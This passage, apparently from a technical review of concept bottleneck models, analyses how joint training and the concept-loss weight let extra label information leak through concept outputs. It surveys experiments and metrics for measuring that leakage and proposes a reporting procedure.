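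Sampling still leaves a problem because the plain hard model draws each concept separately. If a patient has either a mild or a severe fever and the encoder gives each a probability of 0.5, a quarter of the draws contain both and a quarter contain neither. The autoregressive model predicts concepts in sequence, basing each prediction on the input and the values already drawn. Once it has drawn "mild fever", it can make "severe fever" very unlikely. For the blurry x-ray, it would draw both findings about 70% of the time, which is correct.

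With this change, the hard model is the most accurate of all on the hospital data and within a point of the best joint model on birds, even though its head still learns only from true concepts. On these tasks, then, much of the accuracy loss that seemed to come from avoiding leakage came from an encoder that couldn't represent how concepts occur together. A soft sequential or joint head can partly make up for that limitation by learning what certain patterns of probabilities mean.

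The majority vote is a reason for some caution about the bird result. The autoregressive model got all 112 concepts right in 81.4% of photos and the species right in 81.7%. These figures are so close that the first few concepts may largely determine the species, and the encoder may then fill in the rest of that species' profile. The method also takes more computation. An epoch took 173 seconds instead of 27 on the hospital data and 83 instead of 51 on birds.

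### When the cost is large and when it is near zero

Parisini and colleagues compared hard, independently trained models with soft, jointly trained ones while varying the concept list and the difficulty of the label rule. They trained the soft models with a fairly high λ, which limits leakage. Each cell gives task accuracy for the soft model, then for the hard one.

| Dataset | Full concept list | Shortened list | Rule too complex for the linear head |
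|---|---|---|---|
| Three-number problem | 0.988, 0.990 | 0.799, 0.787 | 0.776, 0.713 |
| dSprites (flat shapes) | 0.935, 0.944 | 0.682, 0.701 | 0.983, 0.928 |
| 3dshapes (3D scenes) | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.675, 0.653 | 0.998, 0.854 |

With a complete set of concepts and a suitable label predictor, the hard models lose no accuracy. This also held when the concepts were strongly correlated with one another.

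The hard models were clearly less accurate only when the head was too simple for the task. The gap was largest on 3dshapes, where they scored 0.854 against 0.998. With such a head, a joint encoder can learn to do the part of the computation that the linear head can't, but an independent encoder can't learn this because it isn't trained on the label loss. The exact gaps are uncertain. On dSprites, the hard model's 0.928 is well above the 0.807 that Parisini and colleagues report for a linear head trained on true concepts, so the two heads may have differed in some way. Since the true concepts still determine the label in these tasks, a developer could recover the lost accuracy with a more flexible head, but its weights would be harder to interpret.

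A shortened list lowered accuracy about equally for both kinds of model in this comparison, because the high λ kept the soft models from passing on much of the missing information. Independent training loses much more accuracy relative to a model that can pass it on. With 22 bird concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga's independent model identified 47.6% of photos. A hybrid model with 500 additional unlabelled outputs identified 73.3% and predicted the named concepts about equally well. With all 112 concepts, independent models reached 76.0% in Koh and colleagues' experiments, 72.8% in those of Havasi and colleagues and 70.4% in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*. The networks differ, but most of the drop to 47.6% probably comes from the shorter list. A larger head wouldn't recover that accuracy, because an independent head learns from the true concept values, which don't contain the missing information.

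## How the concept-loss weight changes leakage

A developer can reduce leakage in joint training by raising λ, the weight on the concept loss. Setting λ to 0 removes the concept loss, so the bottleneck becomes a narrow layer in an ordinary black-box network, and training does nothing to make its outputs match the concepts they are named after.

The effect of a very large λ is easier to see after dividing the joint loss by λ, which doesn't change which model minimizes it:

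$$L_C(g) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,L_Y(f, g)$$

As λ grows, the task term influences the encoder less, and the encoder approaches the one that sequential training produces. The concept loss doesn't contain the head f, so at every λ the best head is the one that best predicts labels from the encoder's actual outputs. Sequential training fits its head the same way. Joint training therefore approaches sequential training rather than independent training, whose head learns from true concepts. Sequential and independent training would coincide only if the encoder reproduced every training concept exactly.

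Even a very large λ may not completely remove the influence of the labels. A large network can often fit the training concepts equally well in many ways, and a task term with a tiny weight can still determine which one training finds.

### How far the outputs move

A small shift in a concept output always costs less than it saves, as the account of joint training showed. The size of the best shift follows from the same two quantities. Take one input, hold the head fixed, and suppose the encoder can set its outputs freely. Let p be the vector of best concept predictions and H the curvature of the expected concept loss at p, meaning its matrix of second derivatives. The slope of the concept loss is zero at p and grows to about H(ĉ − p) nearby. At the minimum of the joint loss, the two gradients cancel:

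$$\nabla L_Y + \lambda H(\hat c - p) \approx 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat c - p \approx -\frac{1}{\lambda}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L_Y$$

Each concept's loss depends only on its own output, so H is diagonal and the outputs can be treated one at a time. With cross-entropy and soft concepts, the curvature is 1/(p(1 − p)). If the label loss falls at rate a as the output rises, the output moves up by about

$$\delta \approx \frac{a\,p(1-p)}{\lambda}$$

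For p = 0.9 and a = 0.5, the shift is 0.045 at λ = 1 and 0.0045 at λ = 10. At λ = 0.1 the formula gives 0.45, which would push the output above 1, so the formula only works for small shifts.

Raising the concept-loss weight λ tenfold cuts the shift in the concept outputs to a tenth and the added concept loss to a hundredth, but doesn't change the direction of the shift. Outputs for uncertain concepts shift the most, because p(1 − p) is largest when the predicted probability p is 0.5.

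This pattern reverses for logits. The curvature with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), so the shift is about a/(λp(1 − p)), where a is now the slope per unit of logit. For the same slope, a logit at p = 0.99 moves about 25 times as far as one at p = 0.5. A λ that keeps probabilities close to their best values may therefore do little to stop confident logits from shifting.

### A smaller shift can carry the same information

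Joint training also updates the head, so when a higher concept-loss weight λ shrinks the shift, the head's weights can grow to compensate. If nothing limits the weights and the outputs are exact, no finite λ prevents the leak.

In the fur-and-tail example, the same weight decay as before limits the weights. The table gives the approximate shift and weights that minimize the total loss at each λ. For the last column, the shifts stay the same, but each output varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05.

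| λ | Shift in each output | Head weights | Probability given to the correct animal | Animals identifiable despite noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | ±24 | 0.97 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.03 | ±34 | 0.89 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.01 | ±34 | 0.67 | 61% |
| Above 225 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |

Without noise, at every λ below 225, fur scores higher than tail for every cat and lower for every dog. The exact outputs therefore identify every animal as a cat or a dog, so the leakage I(y; ĉ | c) stays at 1 bit until λ reaches 225, then drops to zero. Over the same range, the head's confidence falls steadily because the penalty for large weights becomes too high. Measuring the head's behaviour would therefore give quite different results from measuring the information in the outputs.

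The threshold in this example is p(1 − p)/(4μ), where μ is the weight-decay coefficient, so halving the weight decay doubles the λ needed to stop the leakage. Below the threshold, λ limits leakage fairly weakly. The combined penalty for distorted concepts and large weights grows only with the square root of λ, so quadrupling λ doubles the penalty for sending the head a signal of the same strength.

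Rounding can also remove a small shift. In one common 16-bit format, neighbouring values near 0.9 are about 0.0005 apart, so a much smaller shift can disappear.

### The same λ means different things in different papers

The λ values in the sweeps below can't be compared directly, because their effect depends on whether a paper sums or averages the concept losses. Koh and colleagues sum them, so λ = 0.01 on each of 112 bird concepts is equivalent to a weight of 1.12 on the average concept loss. If another paper averages the losses over 112 concepts, λ = 0.01 gives each concept a weight of only about 0.00009.

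The shift formula depends on the weight on each concept's own loss. If the training objective sums the concept losses, that weight doesn't change when the concept list is shortened. If it averages them, cutting the list from 112 concepts to 22 makes the weight on each remaining concept about five times as large, so models trained with the same λ on lists of different lengths also differ in how strongly training pushes each output toward its concept label.

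The losses also differ in other ways. For the bird task, Koh and colleagues give extra weight to errors on concepts that are present, because absent concepts outnumber them by about nine to one. For the knee task, they use squared error on findings rescaled to a common spread. A λ of 1 is therefore not comparable across these set-ups, and only the trend within one set-up is informative.

### Knees, birds and hospital records

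Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best task accuracy among models that still predicted the concepts well. For knee x-rays, they also trained a control model with λ = 0.01. When they replaced all its predicted findings with the true ones, its error in the severity grade rose slightly, whereas at λ = 1 the same replacement made the error much smaller.

Leakage would produce this result, but a weak concept loss also lets the concept outputs take a different scale from the true values. A head trained on bone-spur outputs of 0.5 where the true value is 1 would predict poorly from true values, even if those outputs carried information only about the spur.

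Havasi and colleagues varied λ for soft joint models on birds and hospital records. The table repeats their sequential results as the limit for large λ.

| Model | Birds, label accuracy | Birds, all concepts right | Hospital, label accuracy | Hospital, all concepts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73.9% | 46.1% | 47.6% | 38.7% |
| Joint, λ = 1 | 75.4% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 38.7% |
| Joint, λ = 0.1 | 82.7% | 47.9% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
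| Joint, λ = 0.01 | 82.1% | 0.1% | 47.9% | 32.1% |

At λ = 1, the joint models are already close to the sequential ones, as expected from the large-λ limit. On birds, lowering λ to 0.1 raises label accuracy by 7.3 points without changing the concept measure. The shift argument predicts this pattern, since small shifts in the concept outputs help the head without moving many of them across 0.5. The pattern doesn't prove leakage, because the task loss may also help the encoder find better features. Lowering λ further to 0.01 doesn't improve label accuracy, and the model predicts all the concepts correctly for almost no photos.

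That collapse may be less severe than it looks. With 112 concepts, a model that got each one right 94% of the time, with independent errors, would get all of them right in only 0.1% of photos. Koh and colleagues' joint bird model, also at a nominal λ of 0.01, got 3.1% of concept values wrong, or about 3.5 per photo. If those errors were independent, only about 3% of photos would have every concept right. The two results could be closer than they seem, although the models differ in their concept losses and in whether the head receives logits.

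On the hospital records, a lower λ made the concept predictions worse and didn't improve the label predictions at all. The concept list for this dataset is complete, so distorting the concepts could do little to reduce the task loss.

Raising λ also moves a joint model closer to a sequential one, which responded badly to corrections and lost accuracy in the experiments of Havasi and colleagues.

### Swapping encoders and heads

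If concept outputs mean what their names suggest, a head trained with one encoder should work with another. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested this at different values of the concept-loss weight λ in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They generated images that each showed one shape, and defined ten yes-or-no concepts for the shape's form, colour, size and position. Form and colour determined which of five classes an image belonged to. At each λ, they trained five joint models from different random starts, then paired every encoder with every head.

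| λ | Encoder with its own head | Encoder with another model's head | Head given true concepts | Concept values correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 33.8% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 23.3% | 51.6% |

As the concept-loss weight λ falls, each model's accuracy with its own head stays almost perfect, but its accuracy with another model's head drops to chance (20%). The accuracy with swapped heads varies by more than 20 percentage points between pairs of models. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez attribute this variation to each model having its own arrangement of the outputs, so that a few pairs match by luck.

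At λ = 0.1 and below, the encoders' accuracy (last column) was lower than that of a detector that marked every concept absent. Such a detector would be right 60% of the time, because exactly four of the ten concepts are true of any image (one form, one colour, one size and one position).

At these settings, the outputs hardly represent the concepts, unlike those of a model that predicts its concepts well but also encodes extra information. The label here depends only on the listed concepts, so the conditional mutual information I(y; ĉ | c) is zero at every λ and wouldn't reveal this failure.

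Minimizing the joint loss does not require this outcome either. The λ = 1 models show that one network can predict both the label and the concepts correctly, and such a network would almost certainly have a lower joint loss at λ = 0.01 than the models trained with that weight. Once the label loss is near zero, a weak concept gradient probably just improves the concepts too slowly. A small λ can therefore do more damage in practice than an analysis of the loss's minimum would suggest.

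Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also tried training one encoder with five heads at once, so that a code useful to only one head would reduce the training loss less. Linear heads with identical inputs would all converge on the same solution, so they dropped a random fifth of the concept outputs from each head's input in every batch. This raised swapped accuracy from 26.1% to 48.6% at λ = 0.1, but accuracy reached only 27.1% at λ = 0.01.

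On birds, where λ = 1 was the only weight tested, swapping heads lowered accuracy by half a point (70.7% to 70.2%), and the joint heads identified 99.5% of species from true concepts. The second figure is more reassuring because all the encoders started from the same pretrained network. An earlier bird experiment found that joint models with a shared starting point encode extra information in nearly the same way, so their heads can be interchangeable even when the concepts leak. Swapping can therefore reveal a problem but can't rule one out.

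### Leakage falls, but not to zero

The swap experiment only works on models whose outputs have drifted far. Parisini and colleagues measured smaller amounts of leakage with CTL and ICL, in soft and logit models at low, intermediate and high λ. Besides the bird and skin lesion datasets, they used three synthetic ones: TabularToy, their version of the three-number problem, and the computer-generated images of dSprites and 3dshapes. In synthetic datasets, researchers can choose how the label depends on the concepts and how strongly the concepts correlate, so they know exactly what information the true concepts carry, which is never quite possible with real annotations.

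Leakage fell as the concept-loss weight λ rose, for both kinds of model. In a small two-concept task, where the label is 1 if either concept is present, leakage was heavy at λ = 0.01. The output for the first concept was distributed more like the label than like the concept itself, and that output also strongly predicted the second concept.

At high λ, the scores levelled off at a minimum above zero. Part of that minimum could be an artefact. This version of CTL and ICL sets negative differences to zero before averaging, so random estimation errors can only raise the average. But the same calculation gave hard models scores close to zero, which suggests that most of the minimum score in soft models reflects real leakage.

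The most likely explanation is that the leakage remaining at high λ is roughly what sequential training produces. As λ grows, the encoder approaches one trained on concepts alone, whose outputs still reveal how far an input lies from a concept's boundary. This is an inference, since Parisini and colleagues didn't report scores for sequential models alongside the λ sweep.

The leakage floor was higher for logit models than for soft ones on every dataset, which complicates the idea that the floor is the sequential limit. A sequential encoder trains without the head, so its logits and probabilities come from the same network and contain the same information, and they should have the same floor. Either the task gradient was still shifting the logits at the largest λ that worked, which the curvature argument makes plausible, or the method of estimating information gives higher values for logits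 because they spread out more than probabilities do. Training sequential models on the same data and measuring leakage in both forms of output would distinguish these explanations.

Raising λ further didn't help. At λ of about 10 or more, training concentrated so heavily on the concepts that the models sometimes failed to learn the task. In one set of models, only three of the five training runs at each of λ = 10, 20 and 50 exceeded 90% accuracy. In soft models on 3dshapes, leakage rose again to well above its minimum.

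That rise doesn't follow from the limiting argument, so it probably comes from the training process. With plain gradient descent, multiplying the concept loss by 50 has the same effect on the concept updates as multiplying the learning rate by 50, which can make training unstable. A developer who wants the limit can reach it directly with sequential training. Parisini and colleagues instead recommend finding the usable range for each kind of model by measuring CTL and ICL.

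Across models with different λ and different concept representations, CTL correlated with S_int, the shortfall users would notice after full replacement. This held on all eight dataset versions tested, with correlations ranging from 0.49 on skin lesions to 0.84 on 3dshapes. ICL's correlations were usually weaker.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a term to the training loss that penalizes leakage directly, whereas a larger λ only increases the weight of the concept loss. With the added term, the paper's measure of task leakage fell from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell from 98.18% to 97.97% and concept detection barely changed.

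### Missing concepts and simple heads

Missing concepts and an overly simple head both tend to increase the slope a in the shift formula, so they should produce more leakage at the same λ.

Parisini and colleagues found more leakage with shortened concept lists in 14 of 15 comparisons. The difference was significant at low and intermediate λ. They caution that a high λ isn't enough in general to prevent leakage when the concept list is incomplete.

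The experiment with simple heads kept every concept but added non-linear terms to the label rule, then trained models with a linear head. Given the true concepts, a linear head got 68.7% of labels right on TabularToy, 80.7% on dSprites and 85.9% on 3dshapes, compared with 100% on all three under the original rules. The models leaked more in 7 of 9 comparisons. A high concept-loss weight (λ) generally didn't make up for the unsuitable head.

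Missing concepts can have a large effect even when concept predictions are good. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) classified photos of clothing into ten classes using eight concepts. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all fall under the concept "tops", and no other concept separates them. A linear classifier given the true concepts reached 60% accuracy. A standard concept bottleneck model reached 91.2%, close to the 92.7% of an ordinary network, and predicted 96.7% of concept values correctly. As the researchers corrected its concept predictions, its accuracy fell to the 60% level.

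One remedy for leakage, which doesn't depend on the concept-loss weight λ, is to limit which concepts the head can use for each class. A designer specifies these links in a graph. The score for "T-shirt" then depends only on the "tops" output, so the model can't use the "shoes" output to encode the difference between a T-shirt and a pullover. Accuracy with this restriction was 57.3%.

Without it, making related concepts compete for a fixed total probability reduced the excess over 60% from 30.3 points to 7.6. Kalampalikis and colleagues count leakage as zero whenever accuracy is below what the true concepts allow. The restricted model's outputs could still contain some extra information, but it evidently didn't help the head much.

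### Concept embedding models

In every model so far, the concept loss acts on the same numbers that the head receives, but in concept embedding models it does not. For each concept i, the encoder produces two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and computes a probability ĉ_i from them. The concept loss acts on ĉ_i, while the head receives an average of the two vectors, weighted by ĉ_i for "present" and 1 − ĉ_i for "absent".

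The concept loss applies only to the probability ĉ_i, so the vectors can contain anything else about the image as long as the probability can still be computed from them. This lets the models reach high accuracy even when concepts are missing. On birds, removing up to 90% of the concepts barely changed their task accuracy.

Parisini and colleagues found that raising λ in these models lowered CTL and ICL for the probabilities, much as in ordinary bottleneck models. But the vectors, which the head uses, became more informative about other concepts as well as their own. They found no setting that both improved concept learning and reduced this interconcept leakage.

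Their metric for the vectors is less strict than ICL. It measures how well the vector for one concept predicts the true value of another, without subtracting the information the true concepts share. (Estimates of information are biased by the number of dimensions, so comparing vectors with single values would be misleading.) On birds, where many attributes occur together, a vector that gets better at predicting a black wing will also get better at predicting a black tail, which needn't be leakage. This is less of a concern for the synthetic data, which they set up with only weak correlations between concepts. Plots of the vectors for these data also show clusters that correspond to the values of other concepts.

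In standard training, developers randomly replace some predicted probabilities with true values so that these models respond to corrections. A true value of 1 selects the "present" vector and a true value of 0 selects the "absent" one. The encoder can therefore learn to put more label information in whichever vector matches the truth. Correcting a concept then improves the prediction partly because the selected vector contains label information. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it on TabularToy and birds, but not on the other three datasets. It was stronger when both λ and the replacement rate were high.

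In a single comparison, *Measuring What Matters* also found more leakage in a concept embedding model than in a standard one. The embedding model had a CTL of 0.098 and an ICL of 0.024, both about twice the standard model's scores. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the richer vectors tend to amplify leakage. In these models, a high λ and low leakage in the displayed probabilities are weak evidence that the vectors used for prediction have low leakage too.

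## Why task and concept accuracy can hide leakage

Researchers usually judge a concept bottleneck model by its task accuracy and its concept accuracy. A model can score well on both and still leak heavily.

Task accuracy is the share of labels the model gets right, regardless of how the head predicts them. Leakage raises it by helping the head get more labels right. Concept accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 each output falls. Outputs of 0.55 and 0.99 both count as "present", so an encoder can vary an output within that range to carry extra information without losing accuracy. For example, if each of a bird model's 112 outputs had two distinguishable levels on each side of 0.5, it could carry one extra bit. Eight outputs could then identify any of the 200 species, because eight bits allow 256 combinations.

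Other common concept scores share this weakness. F1 uses the same threshold. AUC has no threshold, but it reaches its maximum of 1 whenever every image with the concept scores higher than every image without it, however much the scores vary within each group. Parisini and colleagues found that concept AUC could distinguish a leaky model from a hard one in a small two-concept task, but not in more complex tasks.

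### Pairs of models with the same accuracy

To show how much accuracy can hide, Parisini and colleagues picked pairs of joint models with nearly identical accuracies but different values of S_int, the shortfall after full replacement.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | S_int |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Soft, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
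| dSprites | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

On all three datasets, a head trained on true concepts gets essentially every label right. The second 3dshapes model's S_int of 0.674 therefore means that it gets only about 33% of labels right when true values replace its concept outputs, even though all of those outputs were already on the correct side of 0.5.

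The 3dshapes pair is the cleanest comparison because both heads take probabilities, so a 0 or a 1 can be entered directly. In the TabularToy pair, one head takes probabilities and the other takes logits, so part of the difference could come from converting true values into logits. That conversion doesn't always cause a drop, since the dSprites model with λ = 5 also takes logits and shows no drop. The second model in each pair also has higher leakage scores on both CTL and ICL. These are single models chosen for the contrast, so they show that severe leakage can go undetected when only accuracy is measured, but not how often this happens.

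Koh and colleagues' bird models show a similar pattern. The joint model beat the independent model on both task and concept accuracy, but only the independent model improved with corrections, though the earlier caveat about replacement logits applies here too. Koh and colleagues concluded that task and concept accuracy alone can't predict how well a model will respond to corrections.

### What an average over concepts leaves out

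Concept accuracy is usually averaged over all concepts and images, so it can be high even when few images have every concept right, as in the λ sweep on birds. If a model predicted each of 112 concepts correctly in 97% of images, and its errors were independent, it would get all 112 right in only about 3% of images (0.97¹¹² ≈ 0.033).

Real errors are rarely independent. At 97% accuracy per concept, the errors could all fall in the same 3% of images or be spread so evenly that every image has at least one. The share of images with every concept right could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 97%.

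For this reason, per-concept accuracy in one paper can't be compared with all-concepts-correct accuracy in another. Koh and colleagues report that their independent bird encoder got 96.6% of concept values right, while Havasi and colleagues report that their sequential encoder got every concept right in 46.1% of photos. The second figure is compatible with a per-concept accuracy as high as 99.5%, even though it looks much worse than the first.

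*Measuring What Matters*, a 2026 study that builds artificial datasets for testing concept models, includes a task in which a model decides whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. The 27 concepts state whether each row, column and block contains all nine digits, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. The encoder predicted individual concepts correctly 97.5% of the time, but it made at least one concept error on 25.4% of boards. If the errors were independent, about 50% of boards would have had at least one. Errors probably cluster because a single misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block at once.

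Average accuracy can also hide which concepts are wrong. The study's other task is to tell two types of fictional robot apart by their body parts. A simulated expert and a language model each corrected concepts with about 80% accuracy. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the benefit of perfect corrections, while the language model's achieved only 11%. The language model did no better than chance at identifying whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

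### What concept accuracy measures on the bird dataset

The majority vote makes concept accuracy on the bird dataset harder to interpret. Saralajew and colleagues found that the voted labels matched what annotators had marked in the individual photos on only about 82% of values. Agreement rose to just 84% when they kept only the labels that annotators had marked as definite.

An encoder that predicted exactly what annotators saw would therefore score about 82%. To reach the 96% or 97% that papers report, it has to predict traits that are typical of the species even when the photo doesn't show them. An encoder could score 100% by identifying the species and outputting its profile, without detecting any individual attribute. Some of the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes, so 82% isn't the ideal score either. But a higher score on this dataset may just mean that the encoder is better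 at recognizing species.

Covering part of the image is a more direct test. When Saralajew and colleagues hid the body part that a concept refers to, the displayed concept scores of a concept embedding model barely changed. Their patch-based encoders, when trained on the voted labels, often used the bird's head to predict concepts about its body, wings and tail. Restricting an encoder to image patches therefore doesn't guarantee that it uses the relevant ones.

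### How model selection rewards leakage

Developers train many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on some criterion. Koh and colleagues chose the λ with the highest task accuracy among joint models that kept high concept accuracy. Leakage can raise task accuracy without lowering concept accuracy, so this rule tends to favour models that leak.

In the TabularToy pair, the logit model is slightly ahead on both task accuracy (0.991 against 0.990) and concept accuracy (0.995 against 0.993), so the rule would select it. Its task accuracy falls by about 30 points after full replacement, while the rejected model still gets essentially every label right. The margins are tiny, but nothing in the rule favours the model that works with true concepts. In the earlier λ sweep on birds, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 also raised label accuracy without lowering the concept measure.

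The same problem arises with the joint bird models, because Koh and colleagues also used task accuracy to choose their learning rate and regularization strength (0.0004 or 0.00004). If these strengths are weight-decay coefficients, the weaker one penalizes leakage less, as in the fur-and-tail example. For sequential models, they chose the encoder by concept accuracy. Their comparison of training regimes therefore also compares two selection criteria, and only the one used for joint models favors encoders that leak.

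Even without leakage, selecting a model for accuracy can make it less correctable. In the robot task, *Measuring What Matters* forced the head to ignore the knee concept, which the encoder couldn't detect. This raised accuracy before corrections because the head no longer used a noisy input. But correcting every concept improved accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unconstrained model. After these corrections, the unconstrained model was more accurate.

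A developer can avoid much of this by measuring accuracy on the validation set twice, once with predicted concepts and once with true ones, and using both results to choose a model. The developer still needs to test the final model, because choosing the best of many candidates on any score makes that score overestimate the model's performance.

### A reporting procedure

A paper could make leakage much easier to detect by reporting four measurements alongside task and concept accuracy: the accuracy of a concept oracle, accuracy after full replacement, CTL and ICL, and the results of retraining with some concepts removed. Each can miss leakage that another detects.

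The concept oracle comes first because it sets the ceiling for task accuracy. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several heads on the true concepts, from linear to more flexible. If only the flexible heads do well, the linear head is too simple. If none does well, the concept list is probably incomplete, although noisy labels can have the same effect. They also suggest training an ordinary network without concepts to estimate how accurate any model could be on these inputs.

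Task accuracy above the oracle's is a warning sign of leakage. Kalampalikis and colleagues define leakage as this excess, except in models with a side channel, which are designed to use information outside the concepts. A poorly trained oracle or coarse concept labels can also produce an excess, as the knee findings showed.

A model can leak even if its task accuracy is below the ceiling. Suppose the oracle gets 90% of labels right. If a model's concept errors lower its accuracy by 10 points and leakage raises it by 8, the model scores 88% and appears to have no leakage. All three leaky models in the table of pairs score at or below their ceiling of 1.000, so comparing task accuracy with the ceiling would miss the leakage in all of them.

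On birds, the ceiling depends on which labels the oracle receives. It is close to 100% with the voted species profiles, so no model can exceed it by a meaningful amount. Saralajew and colleagues measured a ceiling of 37.5% with the attributes marked in individual photos. A model with 75% accuracy is far below the first ceiling but at twice the second. They treat 37.5% as the middle of a plausible range rather than a strict limit, partly because an encoder may detect gradations that yes-or-no labels leave out.

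### Replacing concepts, in steps as well as all at once

Replacing all the predicted concepts with true ones tests whether the head works with true concepts, which the oracle comparison can't do. But reporting accuracy only after full replacement can mislead, because users will often correct just a few concepts. *Measuring What Matters* measured accuracy at several stages of replacement on two real datasets. Derm7pt contains skin images with seven clinician-annotated concepts, and the bird experiment used 25 species and all 312 attributes, as annotators had marked them in each photo. The paper tested a model trained on the human labels and a label-free model based on CLIP.

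| Dataset and concept source | No corrections | A few corrections | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, human labels | 69.0% | 73.6% (up to 2) | 83.8% |
| Skin, label-free | 69.7% | 60.0% (up to 2) | 68.8% |
| Birds, human labels | 39.6% | 42.5% (up to 10) | 70.6% |
| Birds, label-free | 84.8% | 83.3% (up to 10) | 44.5% |

The two skin models start with almost the same accuracy. Two corrections lower the label-free model's accuracy by nearly 10 points, although full replacement lowers it by less than one. In contrast, ten corrections make little difference to the label-free bird model, but full replacement cuts its accuracy by about 40 points. Before any corrections, its task accuracy is 45 points higher than that of the model with human labels, but after full replacement it is 26 points lower. The bird results come from a single training run.

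A fall in accuracy doesn't by itself identify the cause. A CLIP score and a human annotation may differ in meaning as well as format, so the head may predict less accurately from the human value even if the score contains no label information. The study also replaced concept outputs with the model's own answers, rounded to "present" or "absent", to separate the effect of the new value from the effect of overwriting the old one. Rounding removes only the gradations and leaves every answer unchanged.

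Rounding lowered the accuracy of label-free models by 5.2 to 11.3 points on the robots whose concepts it changed, depending on how the concepts were chosen. Replacing the outputs with true values lowered accuracy by 5.2 to 14.7 points. Most of the drop therefore came from removing the gradations, and the study concludes that the models relied on leakage. However, rounding may also have removed some legitimate uncertainty, like the 0.7 for each finding in the blurry x-ray example.

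Poor performance after corrections doesn't always indicate leakage, though Parisini and colleagues write that it does. The robot experiments include a counterexample in ProbCBM, an architecture that replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent" and trains those vectors to match its concept detector. If the detector can't recognize a concept, the two vectors end up nearly identical, so a correction barely changes the head's input and the prediction stays wrong, whether or not the outputs contain leaked information.

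Good results after corrections don't rule out leakage either. An independent model can have an S_int of zero even though it shares its encoder with a leaky sequential model. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a model can leak and still respond well to corrections if training includes the penalty described earlier for label errors made with true concepts.

### What CTL and ICL can add

CTL and ICL measure the outputs themselves, so they can detect extra information that corrections would erase. They also give a value for each concept. In one of the dSprites models, for example, Parisini and colleagues found that leakage was concentrated in some concepts, while another concept leaked about as much as it did in the less leaky model. A developer can use these values to warn users which concepts are risky to correct.

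The scores work better for comparing models than for certifying a single model. Parisini and colleagues propose that model A be judged leakier than model B if both scores are clearly higher for A, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same. If one score is higher for A and the other for B, the criterion doesn't rank the two models.

Both scores consider concepts singly or in pairs, so they can miss a code spread across several outputs. Suppose a dataset has equally many cats and dogs, all with fur and a tail, and the encoder outputs either 0.91 or 0.89 for each concept. It chooses the values at random, except that the two outputs always match for cats and always differ for dogs. Neither output alone provides information about the animal or the other output, so CTL and ICL are both zero. Yet the two outputs together identify every animal, so the conditional measure I(y; ĉ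 | c) is 1 bit. Gradient descent would probably find a simpler code first, but reporting the conditional measure too would cover this case.

Estimates of that measure depend on the classifier, though. Makonnen and colleagues tried three kinds and found that gradient-boosted trees were the most stable, while random forests often gave negative values and sometimes barely responded to changes in the true leakage. A paper that reports the measure should therefore name the classifier and the sample size. Estimates are also less reliable in high dimensions, which is a particular problem for the vectors in concept embedding models.

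A low score can also mean that the model bypasses its concepts. The energy-based model from the robot experiments, which had near-zero CTL and ICL, predicts from the image until a user corrects a concept, then predicts from the concepts. When CLIP supplied the concept labels, correcting at most one concept per robot cut the model's accuracy from 83.8% to 66.2%. To check for a bypass, a developer can train a second model to reproduce the first model's predictions from the displayed concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues tried this for concept embedding models on birds and couldn't reconstruct the predictions, because some of the species information was in the hidden vectors.

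Information can also be present in a form that the head can't use. The robot experiments left some foot shapes out of the training data, and the concept list had no entry for them. A classifier trained on a concept embedding model's vectors for these robots could tell pointed feet from flat ones with 99% accuracy. But the model's head made little use of this information, because it had learned to read foot shape only from the types in the training data. An information score would count all of it as leakage.

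### Retraining with concepts removed

The last measurement tests the training method instead of the finished model. A developer removes the concepts that the oracle needs most and retrains both the model and the oracle, as in the one-concept knee experiment. This test exaggerates how much a model with the full list would leak, but it can also miss leakage. When Parisini and colleagues removed two of the six concepts from 3dshapes, the oracle's accuracy fell to 65.5%. A joint model with a high λ scored 67.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Yet across their datasets, high-λ models with shortened concept lists had significantly higher ICL than models with full lists.

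### Do recent papers report leakage?

Some papers from 2025 and 2026 report leakage alongside accuracy, mostly with CTL and ICL. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* compares both scores with how well the model detects each concept. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports both scores for its clinical models of ARDS, a severe lung condition, and finds that CTL barely differs between the models. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trains a group of models and rewards them for producing different concept outputs, which could encourage leakage. The reward doesn't seem to have done so on animal photographs, where average CTL was 0.157, compared with 0.184 for the baseline.

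Galliamov and colleagues removed concepts from training and reported two older impurity scores, the Oracle Impurity Score and the Niche Impurity Score. The Oracle score is computed by training small networks to predict each true concept from the outputs for other concepts. Parisini and colleagues, who propose CTL and ICL as replacements, found that the Oracle score was well above zero even for hard models and varied too much between repeated measurements to separate their matched pairs. The Niche score tended to be lower for the leakier models. Evidence that a method reduces leakage is therefore weaker if it depends on these scores alone.

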